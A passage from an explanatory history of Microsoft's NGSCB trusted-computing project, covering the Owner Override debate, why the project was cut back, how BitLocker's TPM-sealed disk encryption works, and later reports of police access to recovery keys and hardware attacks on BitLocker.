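The losses all arise where someone else has reason to distrust the computer's owner. A player could run a modified game that reveals hidden information while attesting that it is the genuine one. A volunteer for SETI@home, which spreads its calculations over the public's computers, could send back false results. Schoen thought the change was still worthwhile, because ordinary PCs had never offered these protections, so nobody would lose anything they already had. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* agreed that the change would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security.

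### Objections to the override

Unlimited Freedom compared Schoen's proposal to fixing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and said it would be simpler to drop attestation. This overlooks the difference between the owner and a virus, on which the whole proposal depends. But the post was right that Schoen had left out much of the detail, and he later acknowledged that nobody had done the necessary research on the user interface. In 2004 he also listed dropping attestation as an acceptable alternative. The owner could then check the software without attestation by starting the PC from a trusted disc and sealing a secret. If the software could still unseal the secret later, it had not been changed.

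A second objection was that lock-in does not depend on attestation alone. Both Unlimited Freedom and Stefan Bechtold, who wrote about law and technology at Stanford, made this point. In *Owner Override*, Bechtold described a service that deals only with programs that know a certain secret, which sealed storage keeps from every rival program. Similarly, Anderson's law firm could use an override to pass off OpenOffice as Word and receive new documents from its clients, but it still could not open old documents that Word had sealed.

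Bechtold also thought that the override gave up too much. He criticized DRM but did not want to rule it out, and he thought other services also needed protection from dishonest users. In some cases, an override might be illegal under American and European laws against circumventing copy protection.

Bechtold suggested regulation as an alternative. Services would receive accurate attestations but could reject a program only for security reasons, so AOL could not exclude Yahoo's messaging program because it came from a competitor. He admitted that companies could disguise commercial motives as security concerns, and that the United States was unlikely to adopt such a rule soon. He did not choose between the two approaches.

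The TCG's member companies had resisted Owner Override up to December 2003. They told Schoen that one company might send trade secrets to another on condition that the recipient's PCs restricted how the secrets were used. Because the recipient owns those PCs, Owner Override would let it bypass the restrictions and break the agreement.

Schoen doubted that there was much demand for this, but in 2004 he offered two ways to allow it without exposing the public. An independent body could certify a company's chips to named partners only, though he had not worked out how. Or the chip could produce signatures that took a lot of computing to check. A company could then verify a few partners' machines, but a website would find it impractical to demand attestations from millions of visitors.

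## Why most of it never shipped, and what survived

In March 2004, NGSCB was still part of Microsoft's plans. Cherry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, wrote in *Appendix A, Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (2004) that the first version would be part of Longhorn and follow its development cycle, although customer demand was uncertain. Two months later, Microsoft denied that it had killed the project.

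### Two accounts in two days

On 4 May, during that year's WinHEC in Seattle, the trade magazine CRN reported that Microsoft executives had confirmed that NGSCB "will be canned". But its article, *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage*, quoted milder remarks by Mario Juarez. He said that Microsoft was still working out how to fit NGSCB's capabilities into Longhorn, that many decisions remained, and that the company would use the code in some form. According to CRN, he attributed the change to customers and software companies not wanting to rewrite their programs.

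The next day Juarez told Naraine (2004), of Internet News, that it was "absolutely not true" that Microsoft was killing the project. He also told Foley (2004), in *'Palladium' Is Still Alive and Kicking*, that Microsoft still planned to release version 1 with Longhorn. Yet he confirmed much of what CRN had written. Microsoft was reworking NGSCB so that existing programs could use it without being rewritten. It had left the NGSCB code out of that week's Longhorn preview and had not decided whether Longhorn would include the tools for writing agents. The conference had three sessions on NGSCB, compared with 16 hours of sessions the year before.

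The two accounts differ mainly over whether a redesign counts as a cancellation. In both, the version developers received in October 2003 would not ship unchanged. In *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (Fisher, 2004), Juarez said the fundamental architecture would look the same. Cherry was more doubtful by the end of May, when he wrote in *NGSCB* (2004) that Microsoft had never fully developed the technology and that little was known about its replacement, and advised customers to leave it out of their plans until they had detailed documentation and a new build.

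### What was left in April 2005

Microsoft promised an update by the end of 2004 but did not provide one, IT World Canada noted the following April. That month, Jim Allchin told reporters that the goal had not changed but acknowledged that Microsoft would take a longer and different route to it, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Dusts Off Palladium Security for Longhorn* (2005).

At WinHEC later in April, Microsoft announced that Longhorn would contain one feature from the plan, Secure Startup, which encrypts the disk and checks the software that starts the PC. Allchin described it to Sanders as "the first part of NGSCB" (*Longhorn security gets its teeth kicked out*, 2005).

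Sanders also explained that the redesigned NGSCB would divide the machine into secure compartments for the operating system, computing tasks and administration, instead of shielding individual programs. The compartments depended on virtualization, which lets one computer run several operating systems as if each had a machine to itself. An existing program could in principle run inside a compartment unchanged. BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) reported that this phase was code-named Unity and that Microsoft was still working on protected input and output. Microsoft had now removed the compartments from Longhorn too.

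Microsoft staff still did not call the project cancelled. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, told IT World Canada that the rest "may ultimately be implemented over time". Lemos (2005), in *Microsoft reveals hardware security plans*, quoted a statement from Selena Wilson, a marketing director in the security unit, that the company was "fully committed to the vision". But she gave no road map for the rest, according to *'Trusted Windows' still coming, trust us* (2005), a news report from the same week. In August, Ward (2005) still described TPM support as part of NGSCB in a Microsoft blog post, *TPM in Windows Server Codename "Longhorn"*. No formal announcement of the project's end has come to light.

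Seth Schoen, who attended the 2005 conference for the EFF, did not count Secure Startup as NGSCB. Schoen (2005) reported that NGSCB was late and would not be in Longhorn. His main news for the critics was that Longhorn would not support remote attestation, so publishers and online services would have no hardware-based way to force people to use particular programs. He still found the project troubling because Microsoft was developing DRM that a later Windows could strengthen with the same hardware, even though ordinary software attacks could easily defeat it in 2005.

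### Why Microsoft cut it back

Microsoft's explanation was that customers would not rewrite their programs. Juarez gave Naraine two examples. A large British bank was interested but worried about changing its applications, and an American manufacturer wanted to verify the identity of remote staff and partners with something that worked out of the box. He admitted to Fisher that Microsoft had "set a pretty high bar for entry". Wilson repeated the explanation in 2005. These accounts all come from Microsoft's staff, and the customers are unnamed, but the explanation is plausible because Microsoft effectively admitted a design mistake by giving it. It also fits the design, in which an existing program gained nothing until somebody wrote an agent for it.

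Longhorn made the rewriting harder to justify. Microsoft was urging developers to move to managed code, which runs under the control of a Microsoft software layer instead of directly on the processor. Juarez admitted to Foley that the NGSCB team "did not have a managed code story". A company preparing its programs for Longhorn could not yet know how managed code and NGSCB would fit together.

The need to rewrite software explains the 2004 redesign, but not the 2005 cut. Microsoft meant the compartments to remove that need, but postponed them anyway.

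Hardware was another obstacle. Intel's Kevin Corbett had said in 2003 that the processor needed many changes, according to CRN's *Gates Unveils Next Generation Secure Computing Base*, and that year's demonstration had relied partly on emulators. The *Trusted Windows* report said worries over cost and hardware requirements had forced Microsoft to change its plans again, though it did not attribute this to anyone at the company. Even version 1.2 of the TPM, which Secure Startup needed, was only just arriving. HP planned to ship a business desktop with one later that summer.

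In May 2004, however, Juarez told CRN that chip security had advanced faster than Microsoft expected. He was referring to No Execute (NX), a processor feature that marks areas of memory as data so that the processor will not run code placed there. This blocks many attacks that exploit buffer overflows. Microsoft was adding support for NX to Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and CRN's headline suggested that NX was replacing NGSCB. Juarez denied any connection between the two. NX makes it harder to take over a program, but it does not hide a program's secrets from Windows, as NGSCB was designed to do.

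The best evidence about why Microsoft made the 2005 cut points to Longhorn's schedule. Microsoft had planned to release Longhorn in 2005, then in 2006, and by April 2005 in late 2006. Associated Press' *Microsoft unveils security features in new Windows release* (2005) called it "frequently delayed". Manuel Novoa, a security architect at HP, told Sanders that Microsoft "had to cut functionality to meet a launch date". He expected the remaining features in 2007 or 2008. Novoa did not work for Microsoft, but he was well placed to know because HP was building PCs for Longhorn. The analyst Rob Enderle blamed a delay in Microsoft's virtualization technology. Allchin confirmed only that some of the compartment technology would not be ready.

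NGSCB certainly met public opposition. Hinde (2004), in the Purdue University thesis *Trusted Computing*, wrote of "angry protests from many quarters". The evidence that this opposition stopped NGSCB is much weaker. No Microsoft official gave it as a reason, although the company would have been reluctant to say so. The *Trusted Windows* report said that some of the concerns had eased by 2005 and that practical concerns had forced the latest change.

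Enderle said the opposition did affect the "Ready PC" logo, which Microsoft was introducing for computers that could run Longhorn. Microsoft had wanted the logo to require a TPM, he said, but backed down because manufacturers and users resisted. People feared that the chip would let the American government spy on them or would enforce DRM. "Do you implement a technology that a large chunk of the world doesn't want?" he asked. This is one analyst's account, and it concerns the logo, not the decision to postpone the compartments. Opposition may also have made customers less willing to invest in agents, but none of the customers Juarez described gave that as a reason.

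The statements therefore suggest that objections to rewriting programs led to the redesign, and that the redesigned system was not ready in time for Longhorn. Hardware costs probably contributed to both. Secure Startup, the part that survived, does not show which cause was decisive, because it fits all four explanations. It required no changes to existing programs and no new processor, and it was small enough to finish. It also used sealed storage, which Schoen had accepted as useful, without the attestation he had not accepted.

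### How BitLocker works

Microsoft renamed Secure Startup to BitLocker and released it in the Enterprise and Ultimate editions of Windows Vista. It was meant to protect the data on lost and stolen laptops. Disk encryption already existed, but Schoen explained that it often failed because people choose short passwords, and a thief can move the disk to another computer and try every likely password. Long passwords are safer, but they are hard to remember and tedious to type.

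BitLocker keeps the key out of the thief's reach by sealing it to the TPM. During startup, software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers where the chip keeps its record. It can only extend them, which replaces the old value with a new one:

new value = Hash(old value followed by the hash of the next program)

Switching on the PC resets the registers. The first part of the built-in firmware hashes the next piece of code, extends a register with the hash and then runs the code. That code does the same for the piece after it, and so on up to the program that loads Windows. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any stage changes the final result, and later stages cannot undo the change.

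When the owner turns BitLocker on, Windows encrypts the disk with one key, encrypts that key with a master key, and has the TPM seal the master key to the register values of a normal startup. At each later startup the TPM releases the master key only if the registers match. A thief can then try three things:

- If he starts the laptop from his own USB stick, the registers hold different values and the TPM refuses to release the key.
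- If he moves the disk to another computer, that computer's TPM cannot unseal the key.
- If he starts the laptop normally, the TPM releases the key and Windows loads, but he still has to get past the login screen.

Replacing the motherboard or updating the firmware could lock the owner out in the same way. Windows therefore creates a 48-digit recovery key, which unlocks a second encrypted copy of the master key without the TPM. Owners can also set the TPM to release the master key only after someone enters a PIN at startup.

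### BitLocker and NGSCB compared

The two systems share the TPM and the idea of releasing a secret only to software with the right hash, but little else:

| | NGSCB as designed | BitLocker in Windows Vista |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying software | The hardware hashes the nexus, and the nexus hashes each agent | Each stage of startup hashes the next |
| Sealed storage | Any agent can seal its own secrets | Windows seals the key to the disk |
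| Curtained memory | Hides agents' data from Windows | None |
| Protected keyboard and screen | Yes | None |
| Attestation to outsiders | Yes | None |
| Hardware needed | TPM, new processor, chipset, graphics and input devices | TPM and firmware that works with it |
| Changes to existing programs | A rewrite or an added agent | None |

NGSCB and BitLocker were also designed to protect against different attackers. NGSCB was aimed at viruses in a running copy of Windows. BitLocker does nothing about those, because once Windows has started, any program can read whatever files the user can. It protects a lost or stolen computer, so its likely attacker can open the case.

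BitLocker also has to trust more software than NGSCB, which left both the BIOS and Windows out of the trusted code. BitLocker records the BIOS as part of the startup and then passes the key to Windows. If genuine Windows has a flaw that lets a stranger past the login screen, the TPM will still release the key.

BitLocker avoids the dispute over control because the owner holds the recovery key and the software is meant to keep other people out, which is what the owner wants. Schoen pointed out that, unlike DRM, it let authorised users back up all their data or move it to another machine. But he warned that Microsoft could move smoothly from this harmless use of the chip to later ones that restricted the owner, and he again asked for an Owner Override.

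### Later Windows security features

Some of the functions missing from Vista appeared in later versions of Windows in other forms. In 2005 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said the company would build on its NGSCB work to create new virtualization technologies for Windows. These became Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, which is the software layer that runs virtual machines.

Windows 10, released in 2015, can use the hypervisor to set aside memory that the main Windows kernel cannot read, a feature Microsoft calls virtualization-based security. A small separate kernel runs in this protected memory, which can also hold login credentials so that malware in Windows cannot steal them. This does part of what the nexus and curtained memory were meant to do, using virtualization functions that ordinary processors already had. Microsoft also avoided the rewriting problem at first by putting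 its own Windows components there instead of asking other companies to write agents. Ballmer's remark connects NGSCB to the hypervisor, but not to this later use of it.

Attestation returned on a smaller scale in Windows 8, which could send the TPM's record of a startup to a remote server so that a company could check its own PCs. The server still needs to compare that record with reference values, the hashes of software known to be good. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, BitLocker took TPMs to millions of business machines, but the infrastructure for reference values never appeared. That is a later writer's judgement, but it matches Schoen's warning in 2004 that checking each program would be expensive. It also suggests that if Microsoft had shipped attestation in Longhorn, few services might have been able to use it widely.

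Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0. The Ready PC programme of 2005 had not required a TPM of any kind.

### Recovery keys and the police

Schoen thought in 2005 that BitLocker's main advantage might be convenience, because people are more likely to use encryption that comes with Windows. Microsoft has since made it even more convenient. Windows 11 can turn on device encryption, which uses BitLocker's technology, when someone sets up a supported PC with a Microsoft account (PCWPlus, *Egy Windows-frissítés után kizárhat a saját gépedből a BitLocker*, 2026). Many owners do not know that their disks are encrypted until Windows asks for the recovery key. A second PCWPlus article, *A Windows 11 titkosította a teljes PC-det* (2026), reports that new installations have been encrypted by default since the October 2024 version, and warns that a firmware update can be enough to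 lock people out.

Microsoft can store a copy of the recovery key online, which helps owners who lose theirs but also lets the police get the key from Microsoft without attacking the TPM. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the keys to three laptops in Guam while investigating alleged fraud in Covid unemployment payments, and Microsoft provided the keys, according to Forbes's *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data* (2026). Neowin's *FBI bypasses "impenetrable" encryption using BitLocker keys supplied by Microsoft* (2026) called this the first publicly confirmed case. Microsoft receives about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help because the user never backed up the key to Microsoft, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* (2026).

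When Microsoft announced the feature in 2005, Allchin said that if someone left a laptop in a taxi, "no one is going to get at your data". But Microsoft acknowledged that a skilled person could attack the TPM through the hardware. Schoen warned that the protection would look inadequate if such attacks became cheap and easy, and he thought police or corporate spies might automate them.

*Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) describes how a researcher known as Stacksmashing took the BitLocker keys from a laptop in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware. His device reads the key as it passes from the TPM to the processor. In 2005, Barrett had doubted that this kind of attack would be easy. It works on machines where the TPM is a separate chip and the owner has not set a startup PIN. Many newer PCs have the TPM inside the processor, where there is no exposed connection to read.

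Investigators can also buy software for the purpose. *Passware Kit 2026 v4 Simplifies BitLocker Decryption And Adds E01 Export*, published on Forensic Focus in October 2026, announced a new version of Passware's forensic tool with wider support for decrypting BitLocker disks on AMD and Lenovo machines. The tool includes a method based on YellowKey, a BitLocker flaw that Microsoft had patched in June. The headline of Okemwa (2026), *Windows 11's June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor*, called the flaw intentional, but the patch is not evidence of that. In November, TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026) described another method, which needs only a USB stick and the screen reader that comes with Windows.
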